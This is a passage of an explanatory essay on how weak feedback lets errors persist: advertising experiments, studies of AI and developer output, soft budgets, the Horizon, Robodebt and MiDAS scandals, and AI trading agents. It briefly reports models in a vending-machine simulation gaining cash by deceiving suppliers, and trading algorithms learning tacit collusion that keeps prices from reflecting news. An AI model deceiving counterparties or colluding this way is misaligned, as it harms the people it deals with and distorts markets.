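Advertisers have long had to work out how much one activity adds to a company's sales, and they have better data than most departments. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertisements. Each experiment compared people who could see a campaign with a randomly chosen group who could not.

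A typical retail campaign cost $0.14 per person. If the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit, the campaign has to raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return (0.175 ÷ 0.14 = 1.25). The average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign, but purchases were rare and fairly large, so the standard deviation was $75, more than 200 times the increase the retailer is trying to detect.

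The usual test statistic shows how many people this takes:

t = √(N ÷ 2) × (effect ÷ standard deviation)

N is the number of people in each of two equal groups. Researchers usually want t to exceed a threshold between 1.6 and 2 before they rule out chance. The retailer can expect a t of about 3.3 with a million people in each group, but only about 1.0 with 100,000. With the smaller groups, it would miss the effect of this very profitable campaign 74% of the time.

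That test checks only whether the advertisements had any effect. To distinguish a 10% return from a return of zero, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. The published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. Many of these firms could run a randomised trial on a huge number of people and still not know whether the campaign had made or lost money.

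Lewis and Rao also describe a very large experiment by eBay researchers on the ads the company bought next to search results. For searches that didn't mention eBay by name, the best estimate was that the company lost 68% of what it spent, although the data couldn't rule out a 16% gain. The researchers acknowledged that eBay had not known its returns. eBay was profitable at the time, so its total profit gave no obvious warning.

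These results don't necessarily apply to small firms or new products. If a new company sells one thing and advertises it in one place, a jump in sales is easy to explain.

An AI-run department in a large company is in a worse position than the advertisers, because the company usually has only one such department. Suppose a company earns 100 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 million because of exchange rates, demand and so on. It hands customer service to AI, which saves 4 million a year in wages but gives bad answers that drive away customers and lose 6 million in profit, leaving the company 2 million a year worse off.

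If the company compared its profit over N years before the change with N years after it, the same formula would give:

t = √(N ÷ 2) × (2 ÷ 20)

The company would need 800 years of accounts on each side of the comparison to expect a t-statistic of 2. Monthly accounts wouldn't help, because each month contains only a twelfth of the annual effect and still has plenty of noise. If the bad answers cost the company a net 40 million a year, two years on each side would be enough. Profit can therefore expose a loss that large fairly quickly, but the managers would still have to work out which of their many changes caused it.

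The department's own accounts are less noisy than the company's total profit, but here they are misleading. They show the 4 million saved in wages, while the 6 million lost appears as weaker sales in another department's accounts. A manager who looked at each department separately might praise customer service and blame the sales team.

### What companies count instead

Since profit is a poor measure of how well a single function performs, companies often ask staff whether AI is helping, or count how much work gets done. Research on software developers shows problems with both methods.

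In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. It randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

That trial tested tools from early 2025, and its main result is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers who returned for a later study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the 18% as an established gain. But METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their tasks without AI.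 A company could have the same difficulty measuring the effect of AI if its staff won't work without it.

The gap between belief and measurement was found in only 16 people, who may judge newer tools better, but it is still a reason not to rely on staff opinion alone. In its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) treats surveys as a flawed but useful complement to trials and other evidence.

Counting completed work avoids relying on people's opinions of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

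| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Spending on Claude Code per developer per month | $42 | $856 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company reached its target, but AI doesn't account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so even this figure is uncertain.

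The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that were later reversed didn't rise either. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these checks miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and don't show the value of the added code.

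The company knew precisely what it spent and what it produced, but neither figure measured what the work was worth. The spending comes to about $19 per pull request. Spending for 500 developers would be about $5 million a year, and the company's total profit is unlikely to show whether that money was well spent, for the same reasons that apply to customer service.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output closer to what customers receive. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, but raised the number of projects that developers worked on by only 50% and the number of releases (packaged versions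 that people can install) by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for their time. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort. At an elasticity of zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other, and 0.25 is fairly close to that.

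Even releases overstate the benefit if nobody uses them. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. During 2025, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't grow either. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or users haven't found them.

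Nine ratings are a clear sign that something is wrong for a developer whose only product is one of these apps. A company that uses the same tools to write software for its own staff gets no such sign, because the staff have to use what they're given. The study doesn't cover internal software.

### Organisations that someone always rescues

Profit can work as an error signal only if losses have consequences. In the 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that losses at state-owned factories in socialist Hungary often had none. If a factory spent more than it earned, the state covered the difference with a subsidy, a tax cut, an easy loan or permission to raise prices. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Under a hard budget constraint, an organisation that keeps spending more than it earns runs out of money and closes.

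A factory that expects a rescue has less reason to find out why it is losing money, and its managers may do better by lobbying the ministry than by improving their work. Because the factory never defaults, nobody gets the signal that a default would give. Japan's banks protected their zombie borrowers from default in much the same way.

Each rescue can make sense on its own, as Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995. Suppose a ministry spends 100 on an AI system for processing building permits, and the system doesn't work. Spending another 50 would turn it into something worth 70. The first 100 is gone either way, so spending the 50 leaves the ministry 20 better off than giving up. But it will have spent 150 in total on something worth 70. If the people proposing such projects know that the ministry will always pay to fix them, they have little reason to drop the bad ones.

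Many public bodies have soft budgets because the public can't do without them. Closing a town's only hospital would punish patients for a deficit they didn't cause. But even a hard budget wouldn't reveal most of a public body's mistakes. A benefits office saves money on every claim it wrongly refuses, as an insurer does when nobody appeals, so a strict finance ministry would see only that the office was keeping its costs down.

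A private company with one very profitable product can also cover the losses of an AI-run division for years, and head office then plays the same role as Kornai's ministry. The subsidy may be a good investment, since new businesses often lose money at first. But early losses look the same whether or not the division will eventually succeed, so head office needs other evidence to decide when to stop funding it.

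### Removing bad firms without finding the fault

The best reply to this is that nobody needs to find the fault. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can favour well-run companies even if their managers don't know why they are succeeding. Companies that happen to do the right thing make money and grow, and the others shrink or close.

Suppose 500 companies use an AI hiring tool that turns away good applicants, and 500 similar companies don't. Each year 6% of the companies with the tool close, compared with 5% of the others. After 20 years, about 145 companies with the tool and 179 without it remain, so the tool's share has fallen from 50% to 45%. If the tool were bad enough that 15% of the companies using it closed each year, its share would fall to about 10%. Competition therefore removes large faults much faster than small ones, and it can do so without anybody suspecting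 the tool.

But nobody has learned anything about hiring. The owners of a failed company may blame high interest rates, its managers may recommend the tool to their next employer, and new companies can buy it. If a very successful company happens to use the tool, others may copy that company, and the tool could spread even though it does harm.

Lewis and Rao argue that this kind of selection is weak in advertising because firms have so little information about what works. They compared similar firms and found very different advertising budgets. The online broker E*Trade spent 12.6% of its revenue on advertising, Scottrade 8.5% and TD Ameritrade about 1.8%, although all three reported the same gross margin. There may be good reasons for the differences, and Lewis and Rao don't consider the comparison conclusive. But if one of these budgets was badly wrong, competition had not yet removed it.

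Selection also needs companies that do things differently. If every company in an industry buys the same hiring tool, they all turn away the same good applicants, so none of them falls behind the others. A new company could do well by hiring those applicants, but it would first have to enter the industry and choose a different tool.

Competition favors profitable companies, so it removes a mistake only if the company that makes it bears the cost. In the vending-machine simulation, models could add to their cash balance by deceiving suppliers. A dentist who fills healthy teeth earns more than one who leaves them alone, and if patients can't tell the difference, the honest practice is more likely to close.

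## How long have errors lasted in fields without a settlement event?

Government departments, courts and hospitals rarely close because of a mistake, so competition does little to remove their errors. Five well-documented failures give some idea of how long such errors can last.

Three of the five cases come from automated administration: Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system; Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments; and MiDAS, which Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, Robodebt relied on a simple averaging rule, and MiDAS was conventional software that applied fixed rules, so none of them was AI in the modern sense. The other two cases are failures of expert practice: the FBI's comparison of hairs under a microscope, and doctors' use of certain heart-rhythm drugs.

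| Case | Start | Early warning | Official recognition | What forced it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | September 1999 | Before launch, among the supplier's staff | December 2019 | A lawsuit by 555 claimants | About 1,000 convictions and 10,000 people eligible for redress |
| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | A court challenge and new legal advice | More than A$750 million taken from nearly 400,000 people |
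| MiDAS | October 2013 | By August 2015, from claimants' lawyers | December 2016 | A review requested by a congressman | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed |
| Hair comparison | By the 1970s | 1978, in a test of crime laboratories | April 2015 | DNA tests that cleared prisoners | Overstated testimony in 257 of 268 trials |
| Heart-rhythm drugs | 1985, when the first of the two drugs won approval | 1980, in an unpublished trial of a similar drug | April 1989 | A randomised trial | In the trial, 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo |

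The time from start to official recognition ranges from about three years for MiDAS to roughly forty for hair comparison.

### Horizon's false shortfalls

A subpostmaster runs a Post Office branch as her own business. She counts the cash, and Horizon calculates how much there should be. If a bug makes Horizon record a £500 deposit twice, the calculated total is £500 too high and the branch appears £500 short. Her contract made her responsible for any shortfall unless she could prove it wasn't her fault.

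Horizon's errors produced a visible event, a cash count that didn't balance. But nobody could tell from the count whether the cash or the software was wrong, and the Post Office treated it as evidence against the subpostmaster. When a subpostmaster paid the false shortfall, the payment became income for the Post Office.

She had little evidence to defend herself with. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, she could see her branch's transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and Horizon gave her no way to record that she disputed a figure. The Post Office could get a record of every key pressed in her branch, but only through Fujitsu, the supplier. Fujitsu could also change branch data without her knowledge, and the judge found that it had probably done so about once a day.

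Individual bugs lasted months or years. The High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 problems, some of which could not affect branch accounts. One of the 29 lasted about five months in 2010, and the effects of another lasted from 2000 to 2010.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that didn't exist, and that subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as it arrived. But each subpostmaster knew only about her own branch. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* reports that the Post Office told its helpline staff to assure callers that nobody else was having problems. In 2003 a judge ordered the Post Office to appoint an independent computer expert in one case. When the expert found faults, the Post Office paid the subpostmaster and had her sign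 a non-disclosure agreement.

A court ruling can be a settlement event, yet courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence without exposing the fault, partly because many defendants pleaded guilty. Prosecutors often charged a subpostmaster with both theft and false accounting, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to admit the lesser offence to make prison less likely. After a guilty plea, prosecutors don't have to prove in court that the money is missing. Between 50 and 60 other defendants were not convicted, but the Post Office did not reconsider the system after those cases.

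In 2009 Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven subpostmasters, and others with similar experiences realised they were not alone. Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired outside investigators in 2012, but it ended their work in March 2015, just before their full report was due. A group of 555 claimants then sued. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 "was not remotely robust". The Law Gazette reported that the judge compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat.

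Even this ruling didn't clear most of the people convicted partly on evidence from Horizon. Courts had overturned only about 93 convictions by early 2024, when a television drama about the subpostmasters caused a public outcry. Parliament then passed a law to quash the rest together. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 611 convictions were quashed under that law.

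### Robodebt's averages

Robodebt took benefit recipients' annual income from tax records and divided it by 26, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. It then compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight. Under Robodebt, the department would infer that she had hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. If she couldn't prove otherwise, it would demand some of her benefits back. The scheme covered years as far back as 2010–11, so she might have needed payslips more than five years old.

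LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that government lawyers told the social services department in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The proposal that went to Cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme and concluded in April that it complied with the law. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another official had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal in 2015, and it cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

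The Ombudsman's review probably made matters worse. It was formally independent but relied on information from the departments it was investigating, much as the review agent for Madison's loan sales relied on Madison's own certificate. Officials could then cite an outside investigation that had found the scheme lawful, and the scheme resumed.

The government's practice of raising debts solely from averages continued until a challenge reached the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop the practice. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

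Estimates of how many people the Robodebt scheme affected differ. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that the scheme recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. People who received a demand but never paid may account for some of the difference.

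### The cases that nobody appealed in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone examining the case. The penalty was 400% of the amount in dispute, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. According to a document in Maryland General Assembly records, lawyers for the unemployed noticed a sharp rise in appeals by people accused of fraud.

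Those lawyers could see a pattern that no single claimant could. One of them, Steve Gray, who ran a legal aid project at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2015) in August 2015 that the system was catching many innocent people. That year the state began requiring employees to review and issue fraud findings.

Federal officials and a Michigan congressman, Sander Levin, pressed the state to review its earlier decisions. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December that the state had re-examined 22,427 cases decided by the computer alone and found 93% of them wrong. Staff had some involvement in another batch of about 28,000 cases. Halfway through reviewing that batch, the state had reversed about 44% of the cases examined, according to the Associated Press (2017), or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency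 making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two batches could also have contained different kinds of cases.

By August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which the claimant had never appealed. WKAR (2017), a public radio station, reports that the state reversed about 44,000 of them, or roughly 70%, and was refunding $20.8 million. We lack a similar count for insurance denials that patients didn't appeal. The state's count doesn't measure how often insurers are wrong, but it shows that tens of thousands of official decisions can go unchallenged even when most of them are wrong.

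A reversal means the agency no longer stood by its finding of fraud. Some of those claimants may still have received, through an honest mistake, money they weren't entitled to. About 3,000 people who sued waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Hairs that looked alike

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. They could say that two hairs looked alike. But nobody knew how many other people had hair that looked the same, so examiners had no sound basis for telling a jury how likely it was that the hair came from the defendant.

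The trial gave the examiner misleading feedback. If the jury convicted, he could take the verdict as a sign that he had been right, even though his testimony might have been what persuaded them.

In 1978 a national testing programme sent hair samples to crime laboratories. Depending on the sample, 28% to 68% of the laboratories' responses were unacceptable. Courts continued to admit hair comparison evidence.

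DNA testing made it possible to check examiners' judgments without relying on how the hairs looked. Mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, can be recovered from a hair without its root. In 2002 Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, who had both worked at the FBI laboratory, published a comparison of the two methods. Of 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had judged similar, DNA showed that nine pairs came from different people. DNA can reveal such an error years after a trial only if somebody has kept the hair or another sample from the crime.

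The FBI had to review its hair cases more widely after DNA tests cleared prisoners whose evidence had survived. In 2009 DNA testing cleared Donald Gates, who had spent more than 27 years in prison for a murder after an FBI examiner linked his hair to the victim. DNA cleared two more men from Washington in 2012, and the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to re-examine old cases with two outside groups, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They announced in April 2015 that examiners had overstated the evidence in 257 of the first 268 trials in which hair evidence had helped the prosecution. In 33 of those trials, the defendant received a death sentence.

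The reviewers checked whether examiners had claimed more than the science could support, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how many hair comparisons were wrong or how many defendants were innocent. Showing who was innocent still requires DNA or other evidence.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, in the hope of preventing these deaths. A heart monitor could show within days that the drugs were suppressing the beats.

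When a patient died anyway, her doctor could easily attribute the death to her damaged heart. As in the radiotherapy example, the doctor had no comparison group to check that explanation against.

A British trial had found a possible danger in 1980. It gave fewer than a hundred heart-attack patients either a placebo or lorcainide, a drug of the same class. Nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers thought the difference might be due to chance, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results didn't appear in print until 1993.

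The US government-funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient to find the patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients, for whom the treatment appeared to work, to stay on the drug or take a placebo.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in April 1989. The final report, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991), found that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about five extra deaths for every 100 patients given the drugs.

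An individual doctor would have struggled to notice the extra deaths. Among 20 such patients, a doctor could expect 1.7 deaths in ten months on the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference of one death among people who were already seriously ill.

The journalist Thomas Moore later estimated that drugs of this class had killed tens of thousands of Americans. He extrapolated from trial results to ordinary patients, so his figure is far less certain than the trial's count.

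### Who knew, and who would listen

In each case, someone had evidence from outside the system in question. Robodebt's targets had payslips, and the prisoners had DNA evidence. CAST had a control group, which was independent of doctors' opinions even though doctors ran the trial. Subpostmasters were in the weakest position, because Fujitsu held the best evidence about their branches and they needed a court to obtain it.

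An AI agent's log will help the victim of an error only if she can obtain it and it goes back far enough.

Bringing many cases together mattered almost as much as independent evidence. One shortfall could be a subpostmaster's own mistake, and one death could be due to heart disease, but hundreds of similar shortfalls are much harder to explain that way. Gray's project, the subpostmasters' alliance and the CAST researchers all collected cases that would have meant little individually.

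They also needed a forum that could force an answer, and access to one can be very expensive. The Horizon claimants settled for £58 million, but only about £11 million remained after costs. Obtaining the evidence and rulings that exposed Horizon therefore cost roughly £47 million, which outside funders had to put up without knowing whether they would recover it. The rulings later helped thousands of people who hadn't joined the lawsuit.

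Most of the delay came after somebody had noticed the problem. Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could produce false losses, and government lawyers questioned Robodebt before it began. Faster detection alone would have made little difference in these two cases, because the organisations could dismiss the warnings. In CAST, by contrast, the researchers agreed in advance to decide the question by the number of deaths, and they acted on the result within two years of enrolling their first patient.

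Early warnings look more reliable in hindsight than they were at the time. Almost any large system attracts complaints, and nobody writes an inquiry report about the mistaken ones, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of early complaints should be believed.

### The failures that nobody found

The whole comparison has the same problem, because the table can include only failures that somebody discovered. It can show how failures are discovered, but not how often they go undiscovered. Suppose 100 faulty systems started in 2000, and by 2026 people had exposed ten of them after an average of eight years. That average would be the same whether the other 90 were exposed in 2027 or never.

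The five cases are also unusual in ways that made the errors easier to discover. Subpostmasters and benefit claimants knew that an official had accused them of something, and prisoners had strong reason to keep contesting their cases. A job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may not know that a program was involved, and she would have to find other people in the same position before she could show a pattern.

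A failure can easily be missing from such a table. One example is Capture, Horizon's predecessor, which some Post Office branches used for accounting in the 1990s. An estimated 1,500 to 2,000 subpostmasters used it, according to Flinders, a journalist at Computer Weekly. Some reported shortfalls they couldn't explain, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them too.

In 1997, solicitors for one of these subpostmasters, Patricia Owen, commissioned an independent report from a computing consultancy, which found faults in Capture that users wouldn't necessarily notice. A court still convicted her of theft in 1998, and she died in 2003.

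Capture's possible faults received little public attention until January 2024, when the television drama about Horizon prompted former Capture users to come forward. That September, the consultancy Kroll told the government that there was a reasonable likelihood that Capture had created shortfalls. Kroll found no evidence that the Post Office's legal or investigation teams had taken known bugs into account, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Post Office Capture Software* (2024). In December, about 32 years after branches began using Capture, the government accepted that the software could have caused losses.

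The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which examines possible miscarriages of justice, sent Owen's conviction to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. It has since referred two more convictions, including that of Narinder Aujla, who spent four months in prison. The CCRC's *Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC* describes how the Post Office helpline advised Aujla to carry his losses over to the following week, and how the total grew each time he did.

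Complaints from Capture's users became credible because another system, Horizon, had failed on a much larger scale and then become the subject of a popular drama, although nothing about Capture itself changed between 1999 and 2024. If Horizon had worked well, Capture would probably still not be on any list of failures. A parliamentary committee has warned that unsafe convictions based on other early Post Office systems may also remain undiscovered, according to Computer Weekly's *Second Post Office Capture conviction referred to appeal court*.

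## Do asset prices stay independent when AI agents trade?

Capture's users waited about 25 years for anyone in authority to take their evidence seriously, while a shareholder gets outside evidence every trading day, because other people's trades set the share's price. But that price is a useful check on her judgement only if those people don't all make the same mistakes she does.

AI could weaken this independence. In May 2026 Robinhood, a large American trading platform, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). If most such agents run on the same few models, a price set by thousands of trades could reflect only a handful of separate opinions.

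### Why a price can inform anyone

Hayek explained the basic idea in 1945 with the example of tin. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even though most of them have never heard of the mine. The higher price gives them the one fact they need, that tin has become scarcer.

Somebody still has to find out about the mine, and that costs money. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this cost limits how accurate prices can be. Suppose a share trades at 100 but is worth 110, and finding this out costs a trader 4 for each share she buys. The first traders to do the research make a profit of 6 a share. Their buying pushes the price up to 106, where the gain only just covers the cost of the research. Nobody else bothers to do it, so the price stays 4 below what the share is worth. If prices were always perfectly accurate, nobody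 could earn anything from research, so nobody would do the research that keeps prices accurate.

On this argument, AI should help. If it cuts the cost of research from 4 to 1, the price can rise to 109.

The traders' mistakes must also be at least partly independent, so that one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Statisticians can calculate how much protection a crowd provides. If n traders are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), their average is as accurate as that of this many independent traders:

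effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 traders with an error correlation of 0.3, this gives 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.

| Error correlation | 10 traders count as | 1,000 traders count as | 1 million traders count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of traders can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.3, a market with a million traders is almost no more accurate than one with a thousand. If each trader's estimate is typically off by 10, the average of 1,000 estimates is typically off by about 0.3 when the traders are independent and by 5.5 when the correlation is 0.3.

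Wealthy and confident traders move a real price more than others do, so it isn't a simple average. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the traders share. If traders overvalue a stock by 5 on average, adding more of them won't remove the 5. *An Economy of AI Agents* makes a similar point about AI agents that shop for consumers. Their mistakes needn't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average zero. But if the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, prices could stop reflecting what people want.

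### Can AI traders learn from each other's trades?

Independent information improves a price only if traders act on it, and traders often have to infer what others know from their trades. Galanis tested whether AI agents can make these inferences in small prediction markets with three traders each. The traders bought and sold a security that pays 1 if the answer to a question is Yes and 0 if No, so a price of 0.75 means a 75% chance of Yes.

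The question was whether a company's profit would pass a certain level. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million, and each was equally likely to be Yes or No. No trader knew all three facts, but together they always knew enough to find the answer.

The traders took turns to trade with a program that always offered a price. Under the program's pricing rule, a trader who moves the price makes

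profit = £100 × ln(new price ÷ old price)

where ln is the natural logarithm and both prices are for the answer that turns out to be correct. If she moves the price of Yes from 0.25 to 0.5, she makes £69 if the answer is Yes and loses £41 if it is No. A trader who cares only about the current round does best by moving the price to her own estimate, and the next trader can then read that estimate from the price.

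Galanis used four versions of the game. The table shows how the price would move over the first three trades if every trader reasoned perfectly, and the probability of the correct answer implied by the final price in the median market.

| Version | Each trader knows | The answer is Yes if | The actual facts | Ideal prices | Median probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
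| Medium | One fact | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the easy version, the first trader knows that one of the three facts is Yes. The answer is Yes if at least one of the other two is also Yes, so she sets the price at 0.75. The second trader infers from that price that her fact is Yes. His own fact is also Yes, so he knows the answer.

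The very hard version is based on a well-known logic puzzle. Each trader sees the other two traders' facts but not her own. The first trader sees two Yeses, so the answer depends entirely on her own fact and she sets the price at 0.5. The second does the same. The third trader also sees two Yeses, but she can reason as follows:

1. Suppose my own fact is No. Then the second trader saw one Yes and one No.
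2. If his own fact had also been No, the first trader would have seen two Noes, known that the answer couldn't be Yes, and set the price at 0. She set it at 0.5.
3. So the second trader would have known that his fact was Yes, which makes exactly two, and he would have set the price at 1. He left it at 0.5.
4. My fact must therefore be Yes. That makes three, so the answer is No.

In theory, fully rational traders reach the right answer in all four versions. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with twelve teams drawn from eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The median market reached the right answer in the first two versions, did noticeably worse in the third, and ended the fourth at a price no more informative than a coin toss.

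Letting the agents post public comments made no detectable difference, and neither did giving them more rounds or telling them to plan ahead. Agents in another 1,728 markets received a summary of what had happened in the first set and did no better. People similarly struggle with this kind of reasoning, and most manage no more than about two steps. The models could describe the logic puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked, but none seemed to recognise it while trading.

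In April 2026 he repeated the experiment in 576 markets with three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The next table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth.

| Version | January, four most capable teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The stronger models did better on everything except the very hard version. There, fewer markets failed by pricing the wrong answer as nearly certain (10.4% in April, down from 30.3% across all the January teams), but more failed by ending close to 0.5 (66.0%, up from 37.6%).

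A price near 0.5 is less harmful than a confidently wrong one, but it is still a poor error signal. Someone who sees it can't tell whether nobody knows the answer or the traders have all the facts but failed to combine them.

These markets were tiny, and newer models may solve the hardest version. Galanis also gave the traders correct information, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when their information is wrong in the same way. More capable agents made more money, but each agent made less when the average capability in its market was higher. This suggests that every trader has a reason to use the best model available, and if they all choose the same one, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

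### Traders that learn to hold back

A price can also fail to reflect information because the traders who have it choose not to trade on it fully. Suppose four traders learn that a share priced at 100 will soon be worth 110. Each share any of them buys raises the price by 1 for all four.

| What the four traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 2 | 108 | 4 |
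| Hold back together | 1.25 | 105 | 6.25 |

The traders earn more if they all buy less, but the price then reflects only half of the good news. Each trader can also earn more by cheating. If one buys about 3.1 shares while the others buy 1.25, it makes about 9.8 and the price goes to about 106.9.

Human traders would usually need some kind of understanding with each other to resist that temptation. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading algorithms can learn to hold back without any agreement or communication. Their simulated market has a few informed traders, "noise traders" who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders.

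Each informed trader is an algorithm that uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimate of how much each possible order is worth in each situation, and updates one entry after every trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight the algorithm gives to its latest experience, and δ is the weight it gives to future profits. The algorithm often tries random orders at first, but over time it experiments less and places whichever order has the highest estimate.

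Dou and colleagues found two ways in which such algorithms end up colluding. In markets with little noise and many investors who ignore news, the algorithms collude by reacting to the last price. They trade cautiously as long as that price responded only moderately to the news. If it responded strongly, which suggests that someone bought too much, they all trade aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fall. This has the same effect as a punishment, although it isn't a deliberate one.

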